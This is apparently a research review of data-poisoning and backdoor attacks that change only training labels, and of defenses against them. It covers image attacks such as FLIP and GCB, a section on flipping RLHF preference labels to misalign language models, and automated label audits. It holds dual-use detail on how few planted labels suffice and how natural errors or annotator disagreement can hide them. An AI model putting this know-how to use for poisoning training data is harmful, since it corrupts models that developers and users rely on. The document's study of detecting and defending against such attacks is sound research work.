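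In the main tests on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected never included a poison. Meta-Sift failed when half the images in the attacked class were poisons, as expected from its design. The smallest attack tested on CIFAR-10 that combined a trigger with wrong labels used about 500 poisons, five times the 100 that Tsipras and colleagues planted. The tests counted only planted samples, so a selection with no poisons may still contain natural errors.

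Meta-Sift had an easier task than the inspectors. It could select the 2% of CIFAR-10 where its confidence was highest, while each inspector had to judge every image in a set. If the inspectors had only had to pick the 20 most clearly correct images out of 1,000, they would probably have picked very few mislabeled ones.

### Inspecting text

In text, a clumsy trigger can reveal a poisoned example even when its label is correct. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) asked people to detect correctly labeled poisons among movie reviews. The annotators missed 22% of the poisons when the attack inserted the phrase "I watch this 3D movie", 38% when it forced sentences into a fixed grammatical structure, and 54% when a language model rewrote the reviews as tweets. They missed 64% with the paper's new attack, which gives each review a single trait of casual online writing.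 Zeng and colleagues' inspectors missed a larger share, 86%, of correctly labeled poisons among images.

Natural label errors cannot hide an odd phrase that appears in dozens of reviews, so an attacker who plants wrong labels in text also needs a trigger that people won't notice. Automated measures of text quality poorly predict whether people will notice a trigger. The inserted phrase scored best on one such measure, ParaScore, but was the trigger that people found most easily.

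Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, had people check the labels themselves. They compared their own clean-label attack with two attacks that change labels, one that inserts a rare word such as "bb" and one that rewrites sentences in a fixed structure. Three annotators checked 300 examples chosen at random from the poisoned training data of the three attacks. They judged the following shares to be correctly labeled:

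| Dataset | Rare word | Fixed structure | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| Offensive language | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| News topics | 71% | 83% | 99% |

The paper concludes that the lower figures would make inspectors suspicious, but the annotators answered only whether the labels were right. The results also can't show how many planted labels the annotators missed, because the paper does not make clear how many of the rare-word examples were mislabeled. If all of them were, the annotators accepted 71% to 80% of the wrong labels, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a news topic. More likely, many of the labels were correct, either because the 300 examples included unpoisoned text or because some poisoned examples already belonged to the attacker's class.

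The annotators may also have rejected some labels because the attack damaged the text and accidentally made the label wrong. In one example from Gan and colleagues, the fixed-structure attack turned a review praising "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" into "when you were an hour, it was a success." Gan and colleagues report no comparable figure for unpoisoned examples. The clean-label column is a partial substitute, because these poisons are training sentences with some words replaced by synonyms and their labels unchanged. The annotators rejected at most 1% of those labels, which suggests that obvious natural errors were rare among the sentences the attack used.

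In a second test, three annotators looked at 40 poisoned texts mixed with 160 clean ones and decided which ones a machine had written. Their scores are F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, averaged over the two kinds of text, with 100 as a perfect score. The annotators scored 81 to 87 for rare words, 65 to 74 for the fixed structure and 51 to 68 for the clean-label attack. The inserted rare words were easy to spot from the text alone.

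Asking people to supply labels is closer to what companies do in routine quality checks. *Kallima* (2022) reports a test in which five annotators independently labeled 60 shuffled poisons, 20 of them from an attack that changes labels. Their answers matched the attacker's labels much less often for those 20 than for the clean-label poisons. A company that collected second labels this way could correct many planted labels without anyone suspecting an attack. But all 60 texts were poisons, so the test doesn't show how the annotators would have treated natural errors.

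The quality of the annotators also matters. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) compared attackers' labels with the majority votes of Mechanical Turk workers, who needed an approval rate of at least 99% on at least 10,000 tasks, and with those of locally recruited workers. The paper found the local workers more careful and their results more trustworthy, despite the strict requirements for the Mechanical Turk workers. A cheap check by unselected workers would probably miss more planted labels than these experiments suggest.

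### How the experiments differ from routine cleaning

Inspectors who expect an attack will probably question labels that a routine check would let through, so they miss a smaller share of poisons but raise more false alarms. Expecting an attack has a larger effect on whether they recognize a wrong label as deliberate, because an inspector who knows there are poisons in the data already has an explanation for every wrong label. But it doesn't help when the poisons show no visible signs. In a test described in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants learned what triggers typically look like, then did no better than guessing when they tried to find the one poison in each group of five images.

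The high poison rates probably also make the reported miss rates lower than they would be in a small attack. One image in ten was poisoned in Zeng and colleagues' sets, and one text in five in Gan and colleagues' second test. At these rates, inspectors soon get used to finding poisons and have a reason to keep looking. If only two images in 1,000 were poisoned, their attention would probably wander and they would miss a larger share.

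At these rates, natural errors also provide little cover. Each of Zeng and colleagues' mislabeled sets contained 100 planted errors and perhaps five natural ones, so an inspector who assumed that every wrong label was malicious would usually be right. With 100 poisons in all of CIFAR-10, natural errors would outnumber planted ones by nearly three to one. Tsipras and colleagues did use a realistic number of poisons, but they did the inspecting themselves.

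The study may also underestimate what a well-equipped auditor could achieve, because Zeng and colleagues' inspectors judged tiny images one at a time. Larger photographs would probably be easier to judge. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one dataset, and suggest studying how image resolution affects the results. A real auditor could also sort images by label or supplier, and might then notice that several ships labeled "bird" came from the same person.

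Tsipras et al., Zeng et al. and Gan et al. did not score planted and natural errors separately. In Zeng et al.'s study, counting natural errors as clean slightly inflated the false alarm rate, by about half a percentage point at CIFAR-10's confirmed error rate. More importantly, the results don't show whether the inspectors reacted differently to the two kinds of error. CIFAR-10 is poorly suited to testing this, because five natural errors per set are too few for a comparison. A set of 1,000 ImageNet images would contain about 58 natural errors at that dataset's confirmed rate. Researchers could plant a few wrong labels in such a set, ask people to clean the data without mentioning an attack, and then ask how they thought each wrong label had come about.

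## Backdoors made by changing labels alone

The label-only poisons that Zeng and colleagues showed to inspectors had random wrong labels, which don't create a backdoor. To create one, an attacker who can change only labels has to choose which images to mislabel so that the mistakes together teach the model one particular response. Several attacks do this, and the newest needs fewer wrong labels than CIFAR-10 probably already contains.

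### How a model learns a trigger it has never seen

During training, a network adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch of images. In a conventional attack, an image of a truck with the trigger pattern and the label "deer" changes the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to classify any image with the pattern as "deer". No image of a truck without the pattern has quite this effect, whatever its label. But each mislabeled image changes the parameters in a slightly different way, and an attacker with thousands of images to choose from can find a set whose combined effect is nearly the same. The model can then learn the backdoor even though no training image contained the trigger.

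FLIP, the attack by Jha and colleagues, finds such a set automatically. The attacker trains a private model on conventionally poisoned images, then searches for labels that, when paired with the untouched images, change a model in a similar way during training. The attacker gives the developer only the labels. In the experiments, the effect of training with the new labels at first resembled that of clean training, then abruptly came to resemble that of poisoned training as the search progressed.

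Relabeling images that look like the trigger works much less well than relabeling the ones FLIP chooses. Relabeling the 1,000 images most similar to the trigger in a pixel-by-pixel comparison gave an attack success rate of 17.9%, compared with 16.2% for 1,000 random trucks and 99.4% for FLIP's choices. Relabeling all 5,000 trucks raised the rate to 95%, presumably because the model then called nearly every truck a deer, with or without the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from about 92% to 83%.

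### What FLIP achieves

With 1,000 changed labels, 2% of CIFAR-10's training set, FLIP made a model classify 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.7 points according to the paper's table, or 1.8 according to its abstract. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the image. Results for other triggers and datasets varied widely:

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, 300 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels | Accuracy lost at 1,000 labels |
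|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patches in the corners | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, faint waves | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, three altered pixels | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, faint waves | 24.7% | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% | 1.4 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, faint waves | 31.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 0.2 points |

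Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images, so 1,000 labels are 1% of the total. The paper's appendix gives 51.8% instead of 56.0% for 1,000 labels. Either way, labels beyond 500 helped very little.

These figures are for an attacker who knows the developer's images, type of network and training procedure. When Jha and colleagues planned the attack on one network and tested it on another from the same family, trained with a different optimizer (the rule for updating parameters), 1,000 labels still gave 99.2% in one direction and 83.0% in the other. When the developer instead trained only the final layer of a large pretrained model, 1,000 labels gave 31% and 1,500 gave 40%. Many developers start from a pretrained model, so these lower figures may be more realistic.

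Access to the images matters even more. An attacker who changed 1,000 labels reached 96.6% with access to 80% of the training images, 62.5% with 40%, and only 15.7% with 20%. A crowdworker who labels a fifth of CIFAR-10 sees 10,000 images and would have to deliberately mislabel a tenth of them to change 1,000 labels. That would hardly stand out among CIFAR-10N's workers, whose honest labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, but the attack would mostly fail. Taking a majority vote over several labels per image would make it harder still, because a lone attacker could change a label only where another worker happened to make the same mistake. FLIP therefore nearly requires the colluding group that Jha and colleagues imagine.

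Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, retested FLIP and got much worse results. It was very sensitive to the developer's choice of network and failed on Tiny-ImageNet, traffic signs and even handwritten digits. They were promoting a rival attack, and they required the model to put triggered images of every class, not just trucks, in the attacker's class. Jha and colleagues also found the attack on every class harder, although their success rate with 1,000 labels fell only to 88.9%.

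### Triggers that are already in the images

In other label-only attacks, the trigger is a feature that some images already have. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses a brightness pattern in a small square in one corner. The attacker picks the 5% of images that show the pattern most strongly and labels them all as one class. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker can use an image that happens to have the pattern or add the pattern by slightly changing the pixels.

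On CIFAR-10, one network put 89.9% of the naturally patterned images in the attacker's class, but only 48.2% of the altered ones. For a second type of network, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%. When 2% of the labels were changed instead of 5%, most altered images failed to activate the backdoor, while natural ones still usually activated it. An attacker limited to natural images can't choose freely which inputs the model gets wrong, so the figures for altered images are a better measure of the attacker's control.

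The paper warns against visibly poor labels but sets no limit on how many wrong ones a buyer would accept. It argues that its own false labels are extremely hard to notice because the mislabeled images come from all the other classes in fairly even numbers. This ignores the class the attacker moves them into, which was "frog" on CIFAR-10. If a tenth of the selected images were frogs already, the attack added about 2,250 wrong labels to a class of 5,000. Nearly a third of the images labeled "frog" then showed something else, which anyone who looked through that class would notice.

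GCB, an attack by Xu and colleagues, changes far fewer labels. It trains an image generator to discover a feature that occurs naturally, is easy for a network to detect and has little to do with the image's true class. In one illustration, the feature is the background color. The attack relabels the images that show the feature most strongly, and the generator can later add it to any image. On CIFAR-10, mislabeling 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, gave an attack success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, mislabeling 0.1% gave only 45.9%, but 0.5% gave 92.1%. Choosing a feature by hand worked much less well. A version of the attack that relabeled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10's images had a success rate of 42.9%.

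GCB also needs much less access than FLIP. With a tenth of CIFAR-10's images, it reached 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP in the same test. A single dishonest annotator might therefore be able to carry out GCB if nobody else labels the same images.

An earlier attack exploits annotations that list every object in a picture. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses a combination of objects as the trigger, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. In each training image that contains all three, the attacker deletes "traffic light" from the list, and the model learns to miss traffic lights in such scenes. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the attack changed 1.5% of the annotations. Two types of model then missed the light in 89.1% and 96.1% of the test scenes where an unpoisoned model had found it. On two smaller datasets, where the attack changed 5% of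 the annotations, its success rate ranged from 85% to 94%.

Chen and colleagues say that such changes are hard to distinguish from common labeling mistakes, and cite a report that 30% of the labels in a Google dataset on emotions are wrong. That figure is about judging the feelings expressed in short texts, so it is weak evidence about labels for traffic lights. A better argument is that people often overlook things. An annotator could believably miss a small traffic light in a busy street scene, whereas labeling a truck "deer" would not be a believable mistake. But if the traffic light label is missing from every scene that also contains a person and a car, an auditor could discover the pattern by comparing those scenes with others.

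### Label budgets and natural error rates

The table below compares each attack with the error rates that Northcutt and colleagues found. Only errors with an agreed correction count as clear mistakes. The ratios are approximate because the error rates are lower bounds measured on test sets.

| Attack | Dataset | Labels changed | Attack success | Ratio to confirmed natural errors | Ratio to clear mistakes |
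|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, corner patches | CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 95.3% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| FLIP, faint waves | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.4% | 3.7 | 11 |
| FLIP, faint waves | CIFAR-100 | 2% | 82.2% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Corner brightness | CIFAR-10 | About 4.5% | 48.2% | 8 | 25 |
| GCB | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 98.5% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GCB | CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 92.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Changing 2% of the labels would stand out in CIFAR-10 but not in CIFAR-100. An auditor who checks 300 random CIFAR-10 labels should find between one and two errors without the attack and between seven and eight with it. In CIFAR-100, the expected number rises from about 18 to about 24, and there would be 24 or more errors about 8% of the time even without the attack. The number of labels an attacker must change depends on the trigger. With patches in the corners, FLIP needs to change only 0.6% of CIFAR-10's labels, about as many as are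 naturally wrong.

CIFAR-100 offers somewhat less cover than this suggests, because Jha and colleagues used its broader groups as the attacker's classes. With those groups, mistaking one kind of tree for another is not an error. In CIFAR-100N, about 64% of the wrong labels were also in the wrong group. If the same is true of the original labels, the natural error rate falls from 5.85% to about 3.7%, which is still nearly twice the share of labels FLIP changed.

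The content of the changed labels is harder to disguise than their number. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the attacker wanted the model to mistake large man-made outdoor structures for fruit and vegetables, an error honest annotators are very unlikely to make. GCB changes 50 labels, fewer than the 90 or so clear mistakes one would expect in CIFAR-10's training set, but all 50 are the same class and the images share a feature. An auditor who found several of them might notice the pattern, unless the feature is as ordinary as a green background.

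A developer who expects natural errors can also choose the wrong defense. Some training methods tolerate wrong labels by relying less on examples that don't fit the rest. Xu and colleagues tried five such methods against GCB, and the attack success rate stayed at 100% on CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 94% on CIFAR-100. They say this is because GCB's wrong labels, unlike random noise, are consistent with one another. They say confident learning fails to find the wrong labels for the same reason.

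When the labels come from another company's model, an attack may not need any wrong labels. These labels are often probabilities, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. Jha and colleagues mixed the correct answer with the output of their attack, giving the correct answer 60% of the weight. The true class therefore remained the most probable one for every image, and an auditor who checked only the top answer would find no errors. The resulting model still classified 95.6% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. When an ordinary backdoored model supplied the labels instead, the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

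### Lost accuracy as a warning sign

Wrong labels also make a model less accurate on ordinary images. Xu and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy is directly proportional to the share of labels changed. Their reasoning is that if an attacker mislabels images with some feature, a similar share of normal test images will have that feature, and the model will get them wrong too. An extended version of the paper (2025) more cautiously describes this as an association seen in experiments. FLIP's results on CIFAR-10 fit this relationship quite well. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points with 0.6% of the labels changed, 1.7 points with 2% and 2.5 points with 3%.

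A developer can recognize a 1.7-point drop in accuracy only by knowing how accurate the model should have been. Jha and colleagues knew because they had trained the same network on clean labels. Someone who has only the poisoned dataset would have to guess, and ordinary technical choices change accuracy by a similar amount. In the same experiments, two networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels differed by 1.7 points, and switching to another optimizer lowered accuracy by one to two points.

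Natural errors make the drop in accuracy even harder to interpret because they lower accuracy too. Relabeling 1,000 random trucks as deer, as a careless annotator might, lowered accuracy about as much as FLIP did. The drop is therefore a sign of bad labels, and a developer who already expects bad labels has little reason to suspect a backdoor. If the same annotators also label the test set, the attacker can falsify labels there too, and some of the model's mistakes will count as correct.

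Accuracy within each class can be more informative than overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so an overall loss of 1.7 points could be a loss of 17 points on trucks alone. Xu and colleagues found a concentrated loss when they repeated the multi-label attack. The average score across all classes was about two points lower than under GCB, but the score for the targeted class was about 75, compared with more than 93 under GCB. One badly performing class would need explaining in a carefully labeled dataset, but it would be less surprising in ImageNet, where nearly every "black-footed ferret" label is wrong.

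GCB avoids most of this problem by changing so few labels. With 0.1% changed, the average loss over six datasets was 0.2 points, and no class lost more than 0.5. Training the same network twice can easily produce differences that small.

### Flipped preference labels

Attackers can target language models in a similar way. Developers often train a model on preference data so that it produces answers like the ones annotators chose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An attacker can reverse some of the recorded preferences without changing the prompts or answers.

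*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack on a single topic. The attacker finds the comparisons related to that topic and reverses some or all of them. A reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score answers, then gives the wrong scores on that topic, and the language model learns from those scores. The topic acts much like a trigger that is already in the data. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) says that in earlier experiments RLHF was vulnerable to reversed labels and existing defenses were of limited use. It also presents a way to produce the same reward model with fewer reversals, so an attacker may need fewer reversed labels than a given experiment used.

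*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates a minimum number of reversals for a simplified case of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In this case, the model represents each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only each feature's weight. The attacker wants to change the model's behavior in general, so there is no trigger.

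Let $o_i$ be $+1$ if the annotator preferred the first answer in comparison $i$ and $-1$ otherwise. Let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers, and let $\beta$ be a training setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts. Reversing the preference changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by

$$\Delta g_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

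This change is the same at every stage of training. The original label contributes a push in one direction, and the reversed label a push in the other. The sizes of the two pushes vary as the model learns, but they always add up to the same total. The features have a maximum length of 1, so their difference has a maximum length of 2, and one reversal can change the gradient by at most $2\beta$. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient that the clean data would produce at the attacker's desired model, the attacker has to cancel it, which takes at least

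$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 200, the attacker needs at least 1,000. In a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, that is 5%. Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons would roughly double both the gradient and the minimum, leaving the share at 5%. The actual number is usually higher, because reversals rarely all push in the right direction, and for some goals no set of reversals is enough. For models that also learn their features, the effect of a reversal generally changes during training, so this minimum doesn't carry over directly.

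Such reversals are harder to notice in tasks where honest annotators often disagree. Suppose that a second annotator disagrees with 25% of honest preferences, and therefore with 75% of reversed ones. Reversing 5% of the preferences would raise overall disagreement from 25% to 27.5%, a difference that an auditor could easily miss even after collecting 1,000 second opinions. Only about one disagreement in seven would involve a reversed label. These rates are invented, but they show how disagreement can hide an attack that would be conspicuous in CIFAR-10. If an attacker reversed every preference on one topic, disagreement on that topic would jump to 75%, which would make the attack easier to catch if the auditor looked at topics separately.

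## Experiments with automated label audits

Tests of automated audits avoid the main weakness of the experiments with inspectors, because an algorithm applies the same rule whether or not anyone expects an attack. However, these tests measure only whether mislabeled examples are removed, not whether anyone recognizes that the mislabeling was deliberate.

### Poison detectors on noisy data

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorMBTI*, seem to have found that adding label errors to a poisoned dataset makes the poisons easier to find. If natural errors hide poisons, the added errors should have made them harder to find. The researchers changed 25% of the labels at random in datasets of images, text and audio, then poisoned 10% of the samples. Average detection accuracy was 62.8% without the added errors and 68.2% with them, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.012).

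Detection accuracy is the share of all samples, poisoned or not, that a detector classifies correctly. It is a misleading measure here, because a detector that flagged nothing at all would score 90%. The averages match the combined results of two detectors on 12 attacks, and the two reacted differently to the errors:

| Detector | Accuracy, no added errors | Accuracy, added errors | Poisons found, no added errors | Poisons found, added errors |
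|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 59.4% | 63.8% | 37.7% | 32.7% |
| STRIP | 66.3% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 73.4% |

Activation clustering takes all the samples with the same label, splits them into two groups according to a model's internal representation, and treats one group as suspect. Only about one in ten of the samples it flagged was poisoned, which is no better than picking at random. With the added errors, it flagged fewer samples and found fewer of the poisoned ones. Its accuracy still rose, because most samples are clean and leaving a clean sample unflagged counts as correct.

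STRIP blends a sample with several others and flags it if the model's prediction stays the same, which suggests that a trigger controls the prediction. It found more poisons with the added label errors. A model trained on many wrong labels is probably less sure about ordinary images, so blending changes those predictions more easily, while the trigger still works just as well. But much of the improvement comes from one attack on audio, where STRIP's accuracy rose from 40% to 95%. Excluding that result reduces the overall gain from 5.3 points to 3.2.

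Neither detector compares a sample's label with its content, so neither would flag a ship labeled "bird" just because the label is wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the idea that natural errors provide cover. It shows that detectors that look for triggers can find one despite a large number of random label errors, but it doesn't test a label audit.

### Asking a model whether image and label agree

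Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an automated label audit called VDC. It uses ChatGPT to write a few questions about each class, such as whether the object in an "airplane" image is designed to fly. InstructBLIP, an open model that takes images and text, answers the questions for every image with that label and also describes the image in its own words. ChatGPT then judges whether the description fits the label. VDC deletes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit. Most answers for a ship labeled "bird" shouldn't fit, whether or not the image has a checkerboard in the corner.

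VDC needs no training on the suspect data, so it can't learn the trigger. It found nearly all the poisons and nearly all the ordinary wrong labels, separately and together:

| Images | Planted in the dataset | Found | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Poisons (9%) | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random wrong labels (40%) | 98.8% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Poisons (9%) and wrong labels (10%) | 99.4% | 2.8% |
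| ImageNet, 100 classes | Poisons (9.9%) | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Random wrong labels (40%) | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, 10 dog breeds | Poisons (9%) | 98.7% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 dog breeds | Random wrong labels (40%) | 97.3% | 7.9% |

The results for poisons are averages over six triggers. When CIFAR-10 contained 450 poisons instead of 4,500, VDC still found at least 99.5% of them for every trigger. In the dataset with 4,500 poisons, deleting the images VDC flagged lowered the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

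By these figures, other wrong labels would not protect a poison from removal, but they would make it hard to recognize. If CIFAR-10 contained 100 poisons, VDC would flag all of them along with about 1,370 other images, so someone reviewing the list would find about one poison in every 15 images. At most a few hundred of the others would be natural errors, and the rest would be correctly labeled images that VDC flagged by mistake.

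Zhu and colleagues also ran older methods on the dataset that combined poisons with other wrong labels. Detectors designed for poisons scored far lower than on poisons alone, and the paper concludes that they are inadequate for mixed data. But the lower scores don't show that the other errors hid the poisons, because the score counts both types, and the mixed dataset contained about 4,500 poisons and 5,000 other wrong labels. A detector that found every poison and ignored the other errors would score only 47%.

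The last column below estimates the score each detector should get if the added errors made no difference, meaning that it finds the same share of poisons as before and flags ordinary wrong labels as often as clean images:

| Detector | Clean images supplied | Found, poisons only | Found, mixed data | Expected, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | Yes | 98% | 47% | 47% |
| SCAn | Yes | 95% | 46% | 46% |
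| Frequency analysis | Yes | 74% | 45% | 45% |
| STRIP | Yes | 69% | 38% | 39% |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | 60% | 52% | 54% |
| SPECTRE | No | 77% | 25% | 49% |
| D-BR | No | 51% | 11% | 26% |

(Confusion training is the method from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*.)

The first five detectors scored almost exactly as expected if the added label errors hid no poisons. All five had a set of verified clean images equal to 4% of the dataset. SPECTRE and D-BR had no such set, and both scored less than about half of the expected value. SPECTRE flagged 25% of the wrong labels and 23% of the clean images, barely better than chance. Wrong labels may therefore hide poisons mainly from defenders who have no trusted data for comparison. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two detectors that were already erratic without the added errors. SPECTRE,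 for example, found 97% of the poisons with one trigger and 8% with another.

Confident learning found 85% of the random label errors in CIFAR-10 when there were no poisons, but on average only 36% of the wrong labels when random errors and poisons were mixed. Finding 85% of the random errors and none of the poisons would have given 45%, so it probably found few poisons. That fits the earlier argument that a model trained on suspect labels learns the trigger and then predicts the planted labels. The paper doesn't report separate detection rates for random errors and poisons, so this can't be confirmed.

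All the errors in these tests were artificial. Zhu and colleagues either replaced a label with a random one or moved it to the next class in the list, which in CIFAR-10 turns birds into cats and trucks into airplanes. People rarely make such mistakes. The results of Volkov and colleagues suggest that natural errors also tend to involve difficult images, so VDC would probably miss more of them than of the random ones. That would help an auditor who is looking for poisons, because VDC would flag fewer honest mistakes along with them.

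A poison that resembles an honest mistake should also be harder to find. The researchers tried a simpler check with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. This check found 70% to 82% of the poisons among 100 varied ImageNet classes, but only 4% to 13% among the ten dog breeds. VDC did much better on dogs, partly because its questions cover the features of each breed. When each wrong label was the next breed in the list instead of a random one, VDC found 92% of the poisons.

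### Comparing an image with its neighbors

An older and less computationally demanding way to check a label is to look at the labels of similar samples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used this method against an attacker who changes labels to make a classifier less accurate overall. They expected such an attacker to pick samples that clearly belong to their class, because mislabeling those does the most damage. Those samples would have neighbors with the correct label, so the defense gives each sample the label that most of its neighbors have.

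In tests with 100 training samples, changing 20% of the labels made the error rate 2.8 to 6 times as high, depending on the dataset. The defense brought the error rate back nearly to its original level. It also slightly lowered accuracy when there was no attack, probably because it relabeled genuine samples in regions where the two classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues left the case of an attacker who tries to avoid detection for later work. The same overlap would be useful to such an attacker.

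Dey and Islam applied a neighbor check to CIFAR-10 after FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, had changed 1,500 of its training labels. With $\tilde y_i$ as the label that image $i$ has in the dataset and $N(i)$ as the 20 most similar images, the suspicion score is

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j\neq \tilde y_i]$$

An image's score is the share of its neighbors with a different label. If 18 of the 20 images most similar to an image of a ship are labeled "ship" and that image is labeled "bird", its score is at least 0.9.

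Their second audit compares an image with the average image of each class. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the audit averages the features of all images with the same label. Let $s_{ic}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and the average for class $c$, measured as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is the similarity to the best-matching class minus the similarity to the class named by the label:

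$$p(i)=\max_c s_{ic}-s_{i\tilde y_i}$$

The prototype audit gives an image a score of zero when the image is closest to the average of its own class, and the score grows as another class becomes a better match. Planted labels distort the averages, so the main version of the audit drops the 20% of images furthest from each average and recomputes it.

Both audits rely on image similarity, which depends on the network that computes the features. Dey and Islam kept the audits and labels the same and changed the network. They used a small network trained on the poisoned labels, the same network trained on clean labels, and two sizes of DINOv2, the public image model, which was not trained on any of the labels.

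### Two ways to score a ranking

An audit ranks all the images from most to least suspicious, and researchers usually summarize the ranking with one of two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random planted label ranks above a random untouched one. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the precision at each planted label in the ranking, where precision is the share of labels ranked at or above that point that are planted. A random ranking scores roughly the share of all labels that are planted, which is 0.03 here.

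AUROC and AUPRC can differ sharply when planted labels are rare. Suppose an audit ranks 1,500 untouched images first, then all 1,500 planted labels, then the other 47,000 untouched images. Every planted label ranks above about 97% of the untouched images, so AUROC is 0.97. But precision starts at zero and never rises above one half, so AUPRC is only 0.31. A defender who deleted the top 1,500 images would remove no planted labels.

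Dey and Islam report these AUPRC scores for two attacks, one meant to get trucks classified as deer and the other dogs as cats:

| Source of the features | Neighbor check, truck→deer | Neighbor check, dog→cat | Prototype audit, truck→deer | Prototype audit, dog→cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Same network, clean labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
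| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

On dog→cat, the poisoned network's features are nearly useless for either audit. The neighbor check has an AUROC of 0.546 with those features and 0.967 with small DINOv2. During training, the poisoned network learns to represent the mislabeled dogs as cats, so their neighbors are cats. A defender can't use the clean network because training it requires clean labels, and anyone who has those doesn't need an audit.

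A poisoned network's loss has a similar weakness. A defender who deleted the images with the highest loss until 90% of the planted labels were gone would also delete 14,382 untouched images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. At the same 90% catch rate, the prototype audit with small DINOv2 features would delete 69 and 2,082 untouched images. Some of the 69 may well be natural errors, since CIFAR-10's training set should contain about 90 clear mistakes. The experiment treats the dataset's own labels as correct, so any natural errors deleted would be counted as clean images lost.

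Better features help only audits that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering instead looks for an unusual group within a class, regardless of whether the labels fit. Among images labeled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned network and 0.122 with DINOv2, which is much worse than guessing. The poisoned network represents the planted images as a distinct group because it has learned the attack, which DINOv2 has not. Cats and dogs also overlap in DINOv2's features.

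### What deletion leaves behind

Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images, trained a new model on the rest and measured the backdoor. For a fair comparison, every audit deleted 2,981 images for the truck attack and 2,728 for the dog attack. All the audits below used features from the small DINOv2 model. The probabilities for confident learning came from cross-validation on those features.

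| Audit | AUROC, dog→cat | AUPRC, dog→cat | Attack success left, dog→cat | Attack success left, truck→deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor check | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Prototype audit | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.2% |

Without an audit, the attacks succeeded about 95% and 99.7% of the time. On dog→cat, the prototype audit has the lowest AUROC of the three but gives by far the safest model. AUROC mostly reflects how an audit ranks the many images that nobody would delete, while the backdoor's survival depends on which images rank near the top. AUPRC is a better guide but still unreliable. A smoother version of the neighbor check scored higher than the original on both measures for both attacks, yet each backdoor then worked slightly more often. Those differences were only about three points and could be chance, since the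 success rate can vary by almost as much between repeated training runs. The gap between confident learning and the prototype audit is far too large to be chance.

Confident learning did badly even though the planted images contained no trigger for its models to learn. But FLIP's label changes differ from random mistakes because, on dog→cat, nearly all of them relabel dogs as "cat". A classifier trained on those labels will give "cat" a higher probability for many dogs, which may make the planted labels look less suspicious than the labels of ordinary images that are hard to classify.

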